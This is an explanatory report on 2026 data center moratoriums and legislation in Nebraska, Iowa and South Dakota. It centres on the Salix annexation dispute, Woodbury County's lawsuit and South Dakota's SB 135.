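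Lincoln County, which surrounds North Platte about 200 miles west of the city of Lincoln, rejected a moratorium twice. Its commissioners first voted against one, 3–2, on 8 June after a debate about whether the county's existing rules were enough, according to Peck (2026). Minutes from Lincoln County (2026) show that residents raised data centers again at the board's 13 July meeting. That week the board again rejected a moratorium, despite a large crowd that wanted one or at least strict rules. Planning director Judy Clark said the county was still refining its data center regulations. Within days, election officials confirmed that residents had started a recall drive against three of the five commissioners.

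## Salix and the county moratoriums in Iowa

The June moratoriums in northwest Iowa followed an annexation vote in Salix, a town of 295 people about a dozen miles south of Sioux City. On 8 April 2026 its city council voted unanimously to annex a reported 900 to 950 acres of farmland on the edge of town. About 20 people came to the meeting and only two asked questions, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Salix City Council approves annexation of land* (2026).

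Mayor Kevin Nelson said five or six landowners had applied to join the city. He said MidAmerican Energy, a private electric utility, was studying the site and had options on some of the land, but as far as he knew it hadn't made a final decision. In March, reporters had asked city officials about a data center, and the officials had put off their questions until the April meeting.

Landowners often join a city to get its water and sewer lines. These owners hadn't asked for either, Nelson said, so the annexation mainly affected taxes and zoning. He told reporters that Salix would benefit because the land's property taxes would go to the city instead of the county.

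More residents spoke at the council's May meeting than in April, and they complained about the lack of firm details, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Salix residents raise concerns during city council meeting about land recently annexed* (2026). The land was still zoned for farming, and nobody had asked the city to rezone it.

### MidAmerican's plan and the meeting in the park

MidAmerican confirmed in June that it was considering the site for a data center. In a letter of 8 June, which Oladimeji quotes in *900-Acre Data Center Proposed for Salix, Iowa* (2026), the company told the council that an affiliate, Midwest Capital Group, had acquired options on the property. The affiliate planned to transfer the land to a future customer, which would develop it. MidAmerican said it was in confidential talks with possible customers.

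Tenaska had similarly secured farmland in southeast Nebraska before the public knew who would use it, but its options left the land under county zoning. In Salix, the land had been inside the city for two months when MidAmerican confirmed what it was for, so anyone who might have objected in April had missed the chance.

On 15 June more than 150 people met in the town park, most of them opposed to the project, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Potential data center sparks moratorium push in northwest Iowa*. Steve Corey, who lives near the site and serves on the Woodbury County Zoning Commission, helped organize the meeting. Steve King, a former Republican congressman who had long fought a carbon dioxide pipeline, told the crowd that developers should pay the full cost of their projects rather than rely on subsidies. Janet Yanak, whose property borders the site, objected to taking 900 acres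 of good farmland out of production "to make rich people richer".

Union leaders set up in another part of the park to make the case for data centers. Chad Small, who grew up in the Salix area and represents a union of heavy equipment operators, said the town once had two bars and two auto body shops but now didn't even have a gas station. He added that its biggest landowner was the Catholic Church, which doesn't pay taxes. That makes the tax argument stronger in Salix than it would be in a larger town, because Salix has so few other sources of new revenue.

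### Three county votes in eight days

The next day, Corey and Yanak took their complaints to the Woodbury County supervisors in Sioux City. Corey presented a petition against the project over concerns about its demand for energy and water and its effect on the town's character (Corey, 2026). Yanak knew that the county had lost control of the annexed land, and she asked the supervisors to keep out other projects until they had strong rules.

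The boards of Plymouth and Sioux counties, to the north, adopted one-year moratoriums that same day, 16 June. Plymouth's board voted 4–0, Hayworth reported. Its chairman, Don Kass, had told the county's planning commission a week earlier that he worried mainly about water use and the chance that data centers would soon become "brownfield" sites, according to KLEM. A brownfield is an abandoned industrial property that may be contaminated and is hard to reuse.

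Woodbury's supervisors followed with their 5–0 vote on 23 June. Supervisor Matthew Ung said that the measure wasn't about Salix and couldn't affect land inside cities, and that "all three counties are passing moratoriums in response to what one city did," according to Iowa Public Radio's *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

Ung's remark is good evidence about his own board, which had heard from Salix residents at two meetings in a row, but weaker evidence about the other two. Kass's worries would apply to a data center anywhere in Plymouth County, and Plymouth and Sioux counties also paused battery storage, which wasn't the subject of the dispute in Salix. But all three boards voted within two weeks of MidAmerican's confirmation at the council meeting on 10 June, so the Salix dispute probably affected at least the timing.

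The official minutes of the Woodbury County Board of Supervisors list seven people who "expressed concerns about the Data Center Moratorium", but at least two of them, Corey and State Senator Kevin Alons, supported it. Alons, a Republican who lives in Salix, said MidAmerican had evaded questions about the project's size. Ung called this "chilling" and asked people to see the moratorium as "an olive branch".

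Dean Bradham, a member of a plumbers' and steamfitters' union, thought Woodbury County was too quick to block anything good. He said data centers would bring jobs and tax revenue, and that the county would "be left behind" if it didn't accept them.

### Why the pause couldn't reach Salix

On the day of Woodbury's vote, MidAmerican spokesman Geoff Greenwood pointed out that the moratorium wouldn't affect the Salix site because it was inside the city limits. The Salix project had prompted the moratorium, but the annexation had given the Salix council control of the land's zoning.

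Before the annexation in April, the five county supervisors would have decided on any rezoning, and everyone living near the site could vote for or against them. The decision now belongs to five council members in a town of 295, and people who live just outside the new city limits can't vote in the town's elections. Corey argued that the annexation let developers avoid the kind of county oversight that wind and solar projects had faced.

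The town also has a reasonable case, because the owners wanted to join Salix and the people of a small town have some claim to decide what it becomes. But a project of this size would affect many people outside the town, and the county board was the only local body that represented residents both inside and outside it.

Other developers could also seek annexation wherever a willing town borders the land they want. Inside Climate News reported that Google was already trying to have land in Linn County annexed into the city of Palo, which would exempt the land from the county's data center rules. Unlike Linn County, Woodbury County had no data center rules or moratorium to avoid when the Salix council voted in April, which helps Salix's defenders.

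### Iowa's rules for voluntary annexation

The Salix case is a voluntary annexation, meaning that all the owners of the affected land agreed to it. Iowa Farm Bureau's *Annexation Overview* explains the procedure:

1. The owners apply to the city council. The application must include all their signatures, a legal description of the land and a map showing where it lies in relation to the city limits.
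2. The council mails a copy to the county board of supervisors and publishes a notice in an official county newspaper, at least 14 days before it takes any action.
3. The council votes. If it approves the application, the city clerk files the resolution, the map and the legal description.

The land also has to share a boundary of at least 50 feet with the city. The county board gets a copy of the application but has no vote. Counties have a somewhat larger role in an involuntary annexation, where the board has 30 days to pass a resolution supporting, opposing or staying neutral on the proposal, but under the text published by the Iowa Legislature, failing to pass one doesn't delay the case.

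People living near the site told the Woodbury supervisors that nobody had notified them. That may well be true even if Salix followed the law, because a newspaper notice is easy to miss and a fully voluntary annexation doesn't require the neighbors' consent. Board chairman Mark Nelson said the county "was blindsided as well", which is more surprising, since the council should have mailed the county a copy.

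### The county's lawsuit

In mid-July the Woodbury supervisors met privately with the county attorney's office, then agreed unanimously to ask a court to review the annexation. "We will let a judge decide," Mark Nelson said (Hayworth, 2026, *Woodbury County officials seeking court review on annexation process in Salix, Iowa*).

The county filed its petition in the Iowa District Court on 4 August. Siouxland Public Media's *Woodbury County files petition against City of Salix for land annexation* describes three main claims:

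- Four of the five applications were for land that didn't share the required 50 feet of boundary with Salix.
- The county didn't have enough time to consult the city, make recommendations or pass a resolution before the annexation.
- Salix didn't provide a correct boundary map or correct legal descriptions of the county roads involved.

Iowa Public Radio later reported a fourth, that the city had failed to notify residents properly.

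The boundary claim looks like the most serious because it concerns whether Salix could annex the land at all. It may depend on whether the judge considers the five applications separately or together. If the properties touch one another and one of them touches Salix, the city could argue that it annexed a single block bordering Salix. The county would answer that the council accepted five separate applications and that four of them didn't qualify on their own.

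A state rule on annexation filings gives some support to the claim about maps and roads. It requires a map showing the city's entire boundary, the land to be added and the adjacent roads (Iowa Legislature, 2025). The city must also state whether the annexation includes county road right-of-way (the strip of public land that a road runs along) and certify that it gave the required notice. But a mistake on a map is easier to correct than a missing boundary, and a judge might not undo an annexation over a map error.

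Mayor Nelson said the supervisors were misguided. He told Hayworth (2026), in *With possible Woodbury County lawsuit looming, Salix mayor defends annexation process*, that the city's longtime law firm, Crary Huff, had advised it throughout and had checked the statutes and similar cases. He said the city "followed state law every single step of the way." The legal advice shows that Salix took care, but the advice may not have been correct. In June, Ung had taken a more cautious position than the lawsuit, saying that even if Salix had broken no laws, it hadn't upheld the spirit of transparency.

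If the county wins, the land would presumably become unincorporated again, and Woodbury's moratorium would cover it until at least 23 June 2027. The lawsuit therefore appears to be the county's only way to apply the moratorium to the Salix project. A win might not last, because the owners could reapply for annexation with better paperwork and more notice. If the problem is the boundary, they might have to apply in a different order, starting with the property next to town.

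If the county won, Ung's remark could also become more of a problem, since a developer could argue that the county adopted the moratorium because of this project and then went to court to make it apply. But the developer would still have the same problem that defeated Worthwhile Wind, because neither MidAmerican nor its customer had filed an application or received a permit.

### Google comes forward

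On 8 July, MidAmerican representative Adam Jablonski told the Salix council that the company was making progress on selecting a customer but that "there is no customer, there is no development plan." On 3 August, MidAmerican Energy (2026) introduced Google in a letter to the mayor and council. The county filed its lawsuit the next day.

MidAmerican wrote that the letter was not a project announcement or a request for approval. It said nobody had applied for rezoning and nobody would until there was a specific plan for the public to review. It also promised that any large customer would pay the full cost of the power plants, transmission lines and substations needed to serve it, and noted that the Iowa Utilities Commission would have to approve the electric service arrangements.

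The letter's promise about rezoning is the most useful one for Salix. Because rezoning isn't tied to one project, a council that rezones before seeing a plan gives up much of its bargaining power. The promise depends on the company's willingness to keep it, but the council could adopt its own rule to the same effect.

Trent Fellers, who handles public affairs for Google's data centers in the region, said the company wouldn't seek local property tax abatements or rebates for the project, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Google finalizes agreement with MidAmerican Energy for possible data center in Salix* (2026). He said the tax revenue would go to Salix, Woodbury County, the school districts and other local agencies. If so, the county would still get a share of the taxes from the annexed land, contrary to what the mayor suggested in April.

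Google was more open in Salix than it had been in southeast Nebraska, where it never confirmed the leaked proposal. In Salix, it identified itself before anyone had filed an application and offered to answer questions in public. But it did so four months after the annexation, when many residents had already decided that the town and the utility were hiding something.

### How the council changed its mind

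The Salix council had come close to adopting its own moratorium. More than 100 people attended its meeting on 8 July, which lasted over two and a half hours, according to Siouxland Public Media's *More than 100 people in Salix, Iowa debate merits of data center* (2026). Opponents of the data center submitted a petition for a moratorium with 70 signatures, nearly a quarter of the town if all the signers lived in Salix.

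Twenty people spoke. Some were construction workers who said data centers had helped the economies of Council Bluffs and the Des Moines area. Leo Jochum regretted the businesses Salix had lost over 60 years and thought a data center would help bring some back and lower taxes. Opponents said a data center would ruin a quiet rural way of life. Council member Gene Monk moved to adopt a pause, saying it would take "the heat off the whole process", and the council approved the concept 3–2. Mayor Nelson said the moratorium would need another vote in August to take effect.

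That vote was due on 12 August. Nelson postponed the meeting eight hours before it was due to start because of what he called "death threats and terroristic threats", according to Hayworth (2026), in *Salix Iowa Council meeting to discuss data center topics postponed*. The Woodbury County sheriff's office began investigating. City officials had also received death threats before the July meeting. "We've not had something this divisive," Nelson told Hayworth (2026), in *Salix mayor discusses mood in town*.

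The council finally met on 20 August and rejected the moratorium 3–2. The proposal would have paused data centers for a year while the city considered regulations, and the council could have shortened or extended the pause. Most people who addressed the council supported the moratorium, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium* (2026).

It isn't clear why the majority changed. Tim Skidmore, a former member, had recently filled a council vacancy by appointment. Residents petitioned for a special election, which took place two days before the vote with Skidmore as the only candidate on the ballot, as Hayworth reported in *Salix meeting on data center issue rescheduled to August 20* (2026). Skidmore's arrival might explain the result, or a member who had supported the idea in July might have reconsidered once Google came forward.

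Monk said he thought the council had already passed the moratorium in July and only had to settle the details. That contradicts the mayor's explanation at the July meeting, but residents who heard about a 3–2 vote for a pause could easily have made the same mistake. Monk wanted a year for research, possibly followed by a public vote. "It's too big of a decision for us five people," he said.

Denise Burkhart voted no because she wanted to hear from Google before deciding whether the project was right for Salix. Fellers asked the council to let the company "continue the conversation" and acknowledged that Google hadn't settled how much water or energy it would use. Dolf Ivener, a Sioux City business owner and farmer, called the project a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to create jobs and expand the tax base.

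Burkhart's reason is not a very good argument against a moratorium. The council could still have talked to Google during a pause on applications, and the year would have given both sides time to do so. Her position makes more sense as a judgment that Google might put less effort into a town that had just voted to stop it. A council member might reasonably not want to take that risk with a project that could transform the town's finances.

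The vote also mattered less than the anger in the room suggested, because Google can't build until the city rezones the land, and the council can still refuse. Nebraska's automatic permits don't apply in Iowa. The opponents did lose a guaranteed year without rezoning requests, and they now have to rely on MidAmerican's promise to wait for a plan and on a council majority that many of them don't trust.

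### The Winnebago Tribe's opposition

Hours before the Salix vote, the tribal council of the Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska passed a resolution that "strongly opposes" hyperscale data centers on or near its reservation. Coly Brown, a tribal official, had told the Salix council in July that the tribe's territory was four miles from the town and that a large development could harm an important aquifer nearby. The resolution calls water "not a commodity, but our living relative" (Hayworth, 2026, *Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska announces opposition to data centers near its lands*).

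Brown asked for a government-to-government consultation, meaning formal talks between the city and the tribe as a sovereign nation. Public comments would treat the tribe like any other interested party, with the same few minutes to speak. Tribal council member Keely Bassette Purscell spoke during public comments on 20 August. She told the city council that its decisions would affect her people and that the tribe would "fight like hell" to stop the project. She also invited everyone at the meeting to a teach-in on large AI data centers.

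The tribe had made a similar complaint about Woodbury County. In written comments on the county's plans for nuclear power zoning, Kitcheyan (2025) said that the Winnebago had learned of the plans from press reports and objected to them in a letter in September 2024. She also wrote that the Winnebago believe the 1865 treaty establishing their reservation implicitly secured them enough water from the Missouri River to maintain it, a legal claim that could matter in Salix.

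The tribe's resolution doesn't bind Salix, because the site is outside the reservation. The treaty claim could matter more if a data center took water from the river or from groundwater connected to it. Nobody can judge that yet, since Google hasn't said where it would get water or how much it would need. A consultation before the city considers rezoning would be a small burden on Salix, and it could reveal a water dispute before Google had spent much on the site.

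### Salix after the vote

The council's next regular meeting, on 9 September, began with new rules on conduct. *People removed from Salix City Council meeting* (Hayworth, 2026) reports that officials later removed some people for being disruptive. Mayor Nelson and some council members said they would aim to write an ordinance regulating data centers, on which the public could comment at a later meeting. A moratorium is supposed to allow time for this work, but Salix would be doing it without pausing applications.

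By early December, there was no known court ruling on the annexation and no known rezoning of the land. Woodbury County had scheduled a 9 November town hall in Salix on its own data center rules, which wouldn't apply to the site unless the county won its lawsuit.

### Other Iowa counties

Other parts of Iowa acted before the northwest. When Plymouth County adopted its pause, KLEM listed Johnson, Dubuque, Shelby, Linn, Adair and Clarke as counties with active moratoriums. KLEM was wrong to include Linn, whose board didn't vote until 1 July. Iowa Public Radio's *Linn County considers exception for Google* (2026) described the county's moratorium as recent on 21 July. KLEM may have mistaken Linn's strict zoning rules for a pause. Other reports support most of the remaining names. Iowa Public Radio listed Johnson and Dubuque in June, and Tevis named Adair and Clarke, along with Buchanan and Jefferson,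 in *Left in the Dark*.

Dubuque County, on the Mississippi River, imposed a moratorium without having received a data center application. Hundreds of people attended a planning meeting on 19 May, in person or online, where officials only wanted to discuss possible interest from technology companies. An online petition against data centers gathered more than 7,800 signatures. County officials had drafted a four-month moratorium, but after the outcry the supervisors voted 2–1 for a 12-month one, according to KHAK's *Dubuque County Supervisors Approve One-Year Moratorium on Data Center*.

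Wayne Kenniker voted no, saying that "this simple moratorium is not protection for you or for the county" and that it might put the county "in the wrong spot". He wasn't defending data centers. He may have been worried about a lawsuit, which would be reasonable given the doubts about pauses that Iowa boards adopt by resolution. If so, he had a case for a more careful moratorium, but rejecting this one would have left the county with no pause.

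Dubuque also shows how the boundary rule can protect a county. The city manager said a developer wanted to connect to the city's water and sewer systems, but Tevis notes that the property doesn't border the city, so the city can't annex it. The county's moratorium therefore applies to that land, unlike the land in Salix. That protection would be weaker if a court decided that Salix could annex properties even if some of them don't touch the town.

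Supervisors in Marshall County, in central Iowa, discussed whether they needed an ordinance or only a resolution. An ordinance normally takes three readings and has to be published, while a resolution takes one vote and applies at once. County Attorney Jordan Gaffney didn't think the choice would make a practical difference to enforcement, because he had seen communities across Iowa use both, according to the Times Republican's *Supervisors discuss six-month data center moratorium* (2026). Woodbury's board made the same argument from common practice in its resolution, and the argument has the same weakness here. Madison County chose an ordinance, which would probably be easier to defend.

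In late August, the Marshall County Zoning Commission unanimously recommended a six-month pause on data centers. Officials removed the words "large scale" from the draft so they didn't have to agree on a size threshold. The supervisors adopted the pause by resolution on 23 September, according to the Times Republican report *Supervisors OK six-month data center moratorium resolution*. Ida County was still considering a moratorium on 13 August, when Hayworth published *As Ida County mulls data center moratorium, Salix aims to set next* (2026), but had adopted one by the time Emmet County voted less than two weeks later.

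The table lists 11 counties, including Marshall, which voted on 23 September. With Woodbury, Plymouth, Sioux, Linn, Iowa, Adams, Clayton and Franklin, at least 19 of Iowa's 99 counties had paused data centers or cryptocurrency mining by late September, about the same share as in Nebraska. The real number may be higher, since no one appears to have surveyed every Iowa county. Some of the older pauses may have ended.

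| County | Adopted | Length | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison | 26 May 2026 | 12 months | Unanimous | Tevis |
| Dubuque | 28 May 2026 | 12 months | 2–1; Kenniker thought it gave too little protection | KHAK; Tevis |
| Johnson | By 17 June 2026 | Not established | Not established | KLEM |
| Shelby | By 17 June 2026 | Not established | Not established | KLEM |
| Adair | By 17 June 2026 | Not established | Not established | KLEM; Tevis |
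| Clarke | By 17 June 2026 | Not established | Not established | KLEM; Tevis |
| Buchanan | Not established | Not established | Not established | Tevis |
| Jefferson | Not established | Not established | Not established | Tevis |
| Ida | Between 13 and 26 August 2026 | Not established | Not established | Hayworth |
| Emmet | 25 August 2026 | One year | Not established | Hayworth |
| Marshall | 23 September 2026 | Six months | Not established | Times Republican, *Supervisors OK six-month data center moratorium resolution* |

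## The South Dakota Legislature's choice of local control

South Dakota lawmakers considered a statewide moratorium in February 2026, before most of the Nebraska and Iowa counties acted. They rejected it, and in March they passed a law that protects the power of counties and cities to adopt their own moratoriums. They also turned down new tax breaks for data centers, and a developer then dropped its plans for one of the two largest projects in the state.

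South Dakota's largest existing data center, a cryptocurrency mine in Sully County, uses 30 MW, according to *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a draft memorandum by the Legislature's research staff. But one company, Applied Digital, wanted to build a 430 MW campus in Deuel County, in the far east of the state, and another, Gemini, was planning a center of up to 500 MW in Sioux Falls.

### Why the statewide pause failed

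Senator Taffy Howard, a Republican from Rapid City, proposed the pause. As introduced, the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 232* (2026) would have banned building or expanding data centers with a peak demand of 50 MW or more through June 2027. It would have applied both inside and outside cities, so a developer couldn't have avoided it through an annexation like the one in Salix.

A Senate committee amended the bill on 18 February. The South Dakota Legislature's *Amendment 232A for the Introduced Bill* (2026) exempted projects that had all their permits and grid agreements before July. It also replaced the 50 MW threshold with four tests, and a data center would have counted as "hyperscale" if it met any two:

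- more than 250,000 square feet of space
- peak demand of at least 50 MW
- use for training AI models or other large-scale machine learning
- space shared by customers whose names aren't public

The new definition would have covered a 20 MW AI training center in a large enough building but not a 60 MW center that stored ordinary files in a smaller one, which is odd for a bill about strain on power and water.

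The committee then voted 5–3 against recommending the amended bill, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 232* (2026). Its next vote, on deferring the bill to the 41st legislative day, tied 4–4, KOTA Radio reported. Deferral would have killed the bill because South Dakota's sessions last at most 40 legislative days. Only eight of the committee's nine members voted. After a dispute over whether they could vote again, the senators killed the bill by tabling it 5–3. At least one senator who opposed recommending the pause seems to have hesitated before ending it.

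Local officials and industry representatives had argued that local governments should decide whether to have a moratorium. Howard's supporters replied that counties and cities needed a pause to deal with zoning and infrastructure. Howard's opponents had the better argument for a county that wants more time, since it could already adopt its own pause, but that doesn't help residents who distrust the officials in charge.

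Liz Tiger of Dakota Rural Action, a conservation group, said many residents were in that position. "When you don't have trust in your local government, you start looking elsewhere," she told South Dakota News Watch (2026). She cited a Sioux Falls city council meeting on 6 January about rezoning land for the Gemini project, where she said the council voted one way on part of the rezoning, then brought it back and voted again after people had left. Residents tried to force a public vote on the rezoning but didn't collect enough signatures.

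The House also had a moratorium bill. The South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1301* (2026), by Representative Healy, would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more until the same date as Howard's. Its permanent rules would have required utilities to ensure that other customers didn't pay for power lines or plants that a closed data center no longer needed, and required large data centers to post a bond for the cost of decommissioning. Lawmakers deferred the bill to the 41st day, ending it. Those who liked the cost rules but not the pause couldn't vote for the rules alone, although much of the same idea survived in another bill.

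### Neighbors, noise and secrecy

Lawmakers also cited local control in rejecting rules that would have lasted longer than a year. Another of Howard's bills would have kept data centers at least a mile from residential areas and limited their noise there to 45 decibels, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Local governments could have set stricter limits but not looser ones. The same Senate committee killed the bill 5–3 on the day it killed the moratorium.

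Representative John Sjaarda's *House Bill 1198* (South Dakota Legislature, 2026) was harder to reject on that ground, because it would have given more local governments a say. The Gemini site is near Brandon, a separate city whose residents had no official role in the Sioux Falls decision. Under the bill, a facility that used at least 20 MW and stood within a mile of a neighboring city or county with zoning would also have needed a conditional use permit from that government (O'Brien, 2026, *Legislative proposal would require data centers to get permits from neighboring cities*). "These sounds and noises do not stop at a city limits sign," Brandon resident Erin Taggart told a House committee, which approved the bill 9–4.

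The full House rejected the bill 41–21. Sjaarda had called it "a local control bill". Representative David Kull, who lives in Brandon, said it would take control from one local government and force it on another "whether they want it or not", according to South Dakota Searchlight's *South Dakota House rejects proposal*.

Kull was right that giving a neighboring government a veto would weaken local control in the place where the data center would be built. Sjaarda's bill also had no way to settle a disagreement between the two governments. But lawmakers could have given Brandon a formal hearing without a veto. Under the system they kept, a city can approve a project at its edge and collect the taxes, while much of the noise affects people who can't vote in its elections.

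A bill to ban nondisclosure agreements for data center projects passed a House committee 9–3 but later failed. Nick Phillips, an Applied Digital vice president, opposed it because such agreements allow early talks without alarming people about a project that may never happen. Experience in Salix and southeast Nebraska suggests that secrecy can make people angrier once a project becomes public.

### The tax breaks lawmakers turned down

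Data center companies most wanted a sales tax exemption, and House Bill 1005 would have given them one on equipment and software for 50 years. To qualify, a data center would have needed an electricity contract that didn't shift costs to other customers. The House State Affairs Committee rejected the bill 9–3, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center tax break proposal fails in South Dakota legislative committee* (2026).

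*Lawmakers kill bid to entice data centers to South Dakota* (Ellis, 2026, SiouxFalls.Business) reported that state and local sales taxes come to 6.2% and that supporters said a large data center takes an investment of $1 billion to $2 billion. If all of that were taxable, a company without the exemption would owe $62 million to $124 million, and it would owe more tax whenever it replaced its servers. About 40 other states don't charge this tax. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a technology trade association, told the committee it would be "fiscally irresponsible" to put a billion-dollar data center in a state without incentives when its neighbors offer them, according to the same article.

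House Speaker Jon Hansen criticized the lack of transparency around data centers and objected to favoring technology companies over homegrown businesses. South Dakota is one of eight states that tax manufacturing equipment, so the exemption would have given Google or Meta a better deal than local factories get. That is a fair objection to a special exemption, though the state could also address it by taxing everyone's equipment less.

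Senator Casey Crabtree led a second attempt, Senate Bill 239, which would have expanded an existing rebate program for large projects. The current program covers three years, but under his bill a company could have avoided sales tax on construction for four years and on equipment upgrades for up to 30. State officials would have decided how much of the tax to waive for each project, from none to all of it. According to South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center restrictions earn lawmaker endorsement as fight continues over tax incentives* (2026), the state would have tracked the tax and forgiven it at the end if the company had kept its promises, but could have demanded payment if it had not.

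This proposal was more cautious than a 50-year exemption and came closer to passing. The Senate voted 16–17 on 23 February, leaving it two short of the 18 votes it needed, according to DRG News (2026). The next day supporters asked the Senate to reconsider. Senator John Carley was missing, and the chamber waited nearly 40 minutes while colleagues and the governor tried to phone him.

Carley's vote mattered because it could have produced a tie. Six days earlier, the state Supreme Court had advised that the lieutenant governor may break ties in the Senate (The Dakota Scout, 2026). Carley never appeared, and the motion to reconsider failed 16–17. If the motion had passed, supporters would still have had to pass the bill itself.

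Ryan Budmayr, who heads the state's chamber of commerce, thought the Senate was giving up a rare source of revenue. He told South Dakota News Watch that a bitcoin mine north of Pierre had paid more than $800,000 to the local school district in a year. Tiger answered that the state's funding formula can take away some of what a district gains, as it had with wind farms. Howard and Senator Chris Karr, the leading opponents of the rebate, said the state shouldn't pick winners and losers.

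### What Senate Bill 135 requires

Karr sponsored the bill that passed, Senate Bill 135, the "Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens". It passed its first committee 5–4 on the day the moratorium failed. The committee rejected a rival version by Crabtree that left out Karr's ban on tax exemptions. Karr said "there can only be one" citizens' bill of rights, South Dakota Searchlight reported.

The Senate kept the bill's name but removed the tax ban, weakened the rule on electricity costs and then passed the bill unanimously, according to Dakota Free Press' *Legislature Still Working to Let Data Centers Dodge Sales Tax* (2026), a critical blog post. Governor Larry Rhoden signed the bill on 24 March, and it took effect on 1 July.

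Karr's original text, the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 135* (2026), set no minimum size for the data centers it covered. Opponents said the definition could include hospitals and universities that use a lot of electricity. In March a House committee adopted the South Dakota Legislature's *Amendment 135G for the Senate Engrossed Bill* (2026), which limited the bill to data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more, about as much as 8,000 homes use. The Senate accepted the change. The threshold is low enough to cover the Sully County mine and any hyperscale project.

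The original bill would have prohibited utilities from charging residential customers for any electricity costs caused by data centers. The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 135*, as signed, instead requires utilities to set separate terms for data centers. Those terms must require a data center to reimburse "all costs fairly attributed" to it, including costs that remain if it leaves or greatly reduces its electricity use.

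For example, a utility might build a $40 million substation for a data center and expect to recover the money over 20 years. If the center closes after five, the utility's terms must require the company to pay what it still owes. This requirement is stronger than Nebraska's LB1010, which only allows utilities to charge large customers their full share. But the meaning of "fairly" could be disputed when a data center shares a power line with a town. The law also doesn't require a deposit or other security, so a utility that doesn't ask for one could have trouble collecting from a bankrupt company.

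Before a data center starts operating, its operator must tell each local water provider how much water it expects to use. Each provider gives a written decision on whether the local supply can support that amount. The operator then submits these decisions to the state's Board of Water Management. If every provider says yes, the board must publicly state that the operator has met the requirement.

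The law doesn't say what happens if a provider says no. The operator wouldn't get the statement, and a later section refers to data centers "authorized to operate" under the law, which suggests that the center couldn't open. The deadline is also late, because a company could build the whole center before it asks about water. A county that wants an answer sooner would have to require one in its permit.

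Even with the statement, a data center can't exceed the water limits the board sets after providing for homes and essential public services. These limits could matter more than the first review, since a drought may come years after a data center opens.

In South Dakota, the operator must report its average water use to the board twice a year, and the board must publish the figures. Nebraska's yearly reports also cover electricity and tax breaks, but LB1010 doesn't require the state to publish them.

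SB 135 doesn't add penalties for breaking these rules. The board or a utility might ask a court to enforce them, but a company that files its reports late faces little risk. Howard told KDSJ that the law was a good start and that noise and more efficient cooling still needed attention.

The Legislature passed one other data center bill, House Bill 1038, at the request of the state's Public Utilities Commission. The commission reviews some electricity contracts between utilities and very large customers. Under the bill, it can now charge a data center of 10 MW or more the actual cost of that review. The commission still doesn't regulate data centers themselves, and the research staff's memorandum concluded that it would probably need a new law to do so.

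### What the ban on preemption achieves

Under a one-sentence section of SB 135, the state may not "preempt or otherwise limit" the authority of counties, cities and other political subdivisions to regulate or prohibit data centers. Preemption means that a higher government's law overrides a local one.

One legislature can't bind the next. Lawmakers could repeal this section in 2027 by an ordinary vote, or pass a new law that conflicts with it, and courts would normally follow the newer law. So the section can't guarantee that a county's moratorium or ban will survive.

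SB 135 also gave counties little new power. Commissioners in Lincoln County based a proposed moratorium on an older zoning statute in February, a month before Rhoden signed the bill. In *AI Data Centers in South Dakota* (2026), a July letter to a resident, the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission said that it has no say over where data centers go and that any siting or construction permits are local. The new section mostly keeps the state from overriding counties on data centers, which it wasn't doing before.

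The section could still help counties in court. A developer might argue that the state's water and electricity rules bar counties from setting stricter ones, and a county can now cite a law to the contrary. The word "prohibiting" also gives a county with a permanent ban a better defense than it would have in Nebraska, where the law has no such wording and LB663 can set a deadline for permit decisions. An owner could still bring a constitutional claim.

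The 10 MW threshold applies to the whole law, so the section doesn't protect county rules for smaller data centers. The section also covers only data centers, and the Public Utilities Commission has siting authority over power plants and transmission lines. A county that wants to keep out a gas plant built for a data center would have to rely on another law.

The best argument for the section may be political. A legislator who wants to override county bans will have to publicly amend a "bill of rights" that the Senate passed without a no vote. A determined majority could still do that, but slipping the change into a long economic development bill would be much harder.

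### Deuel County waits for the tax vote

The Deuel County commissioners and planning and zoning board met jointly on 3 February, after residents asked for a moratorium on data centers, transmission lines and power plants. Applied Digital's Martin Vega told them that a moratorium could delay useful discussions and that developers prefer clear rules. Residents wanted time to study noise, traffic and electric rates, and they wanted more say before the county approved anything.

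Jay Grabow, who chaired the Deuel County commission and also sat on the planning board, moved for a six-month pause on data centers. He and Kevin DeBoer, who had seconded the motion, then voted against it, and it failed 1–4, according to minutes in the county's *February 3rd, 2026 Regular Meeting* (2026).

Grabow also said at the meeting that the county wouldn't finish any data center rules until it knew whether the state would pass the sales tax exemption, and that it would drop the work if the exemption failed. This probably explains his reasoning. The House committee killed the exemption the next day. Grabow spoke for it in Pierre, the state capital, but as a private citizen.

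The planning board voted unanimously for a one-year pause on power plants, with a study of their effects on the environment and the community. The county commissioners voted 3–2 to start the process. A developer had filed for a permit in August 2025 for a plant near Toronto, a small town in the county.

Grabow's prediction about data centers came true within two months. Phillips said the $5 billion project, also near Toronto, "doesn't make sense at this time" without tax incentives, and that Applied Digital would let its land agreement lapse. *One data center project 'unchanged' while another 'doesn't make sense'* (Huber, 2026) reported that the company might return if the 2026 elections produced a friendlier legislature. Phillips also said the availability of power could decide the matter.

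Applied Digital had spent years on the site, and it gave up the land rather than just threatening to leave. That counts against Nebraska State Senator Mike Jacobson's view that data center companies don't need tax breaks, although a company that hopes for one next year has a reason to blame its departure on not getting one. Jacobson could still be right about some companies. Gemini described its Sioux Falls plan as "unchanged", though it hadn't found a tenant and said the project would depend on economics.

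The tax vote stopped the project without any action by the county, but it left Deuel unprepared for the next one. DeBoer and another board member, Mike Dahl, had said the county could still draft basic rules for future projects. That was the better plan, because if the Legislature passes an exemption in 2027, Applied Digital or a competitor could apply in Deuel, which stopped writing rules it thought it wouldn't need.

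### Lincoln County declines twice

Commissioner Joel Arends proposed a one-year moratorium in Lincoln County, just south of Sioux Falls, after the petition against the Sioux Falls rezoning failed. The proposal did not target a particular project. Arends wanted residents to help write the standards before anyone applied, "not at the second reading", when he thought it would be too late.

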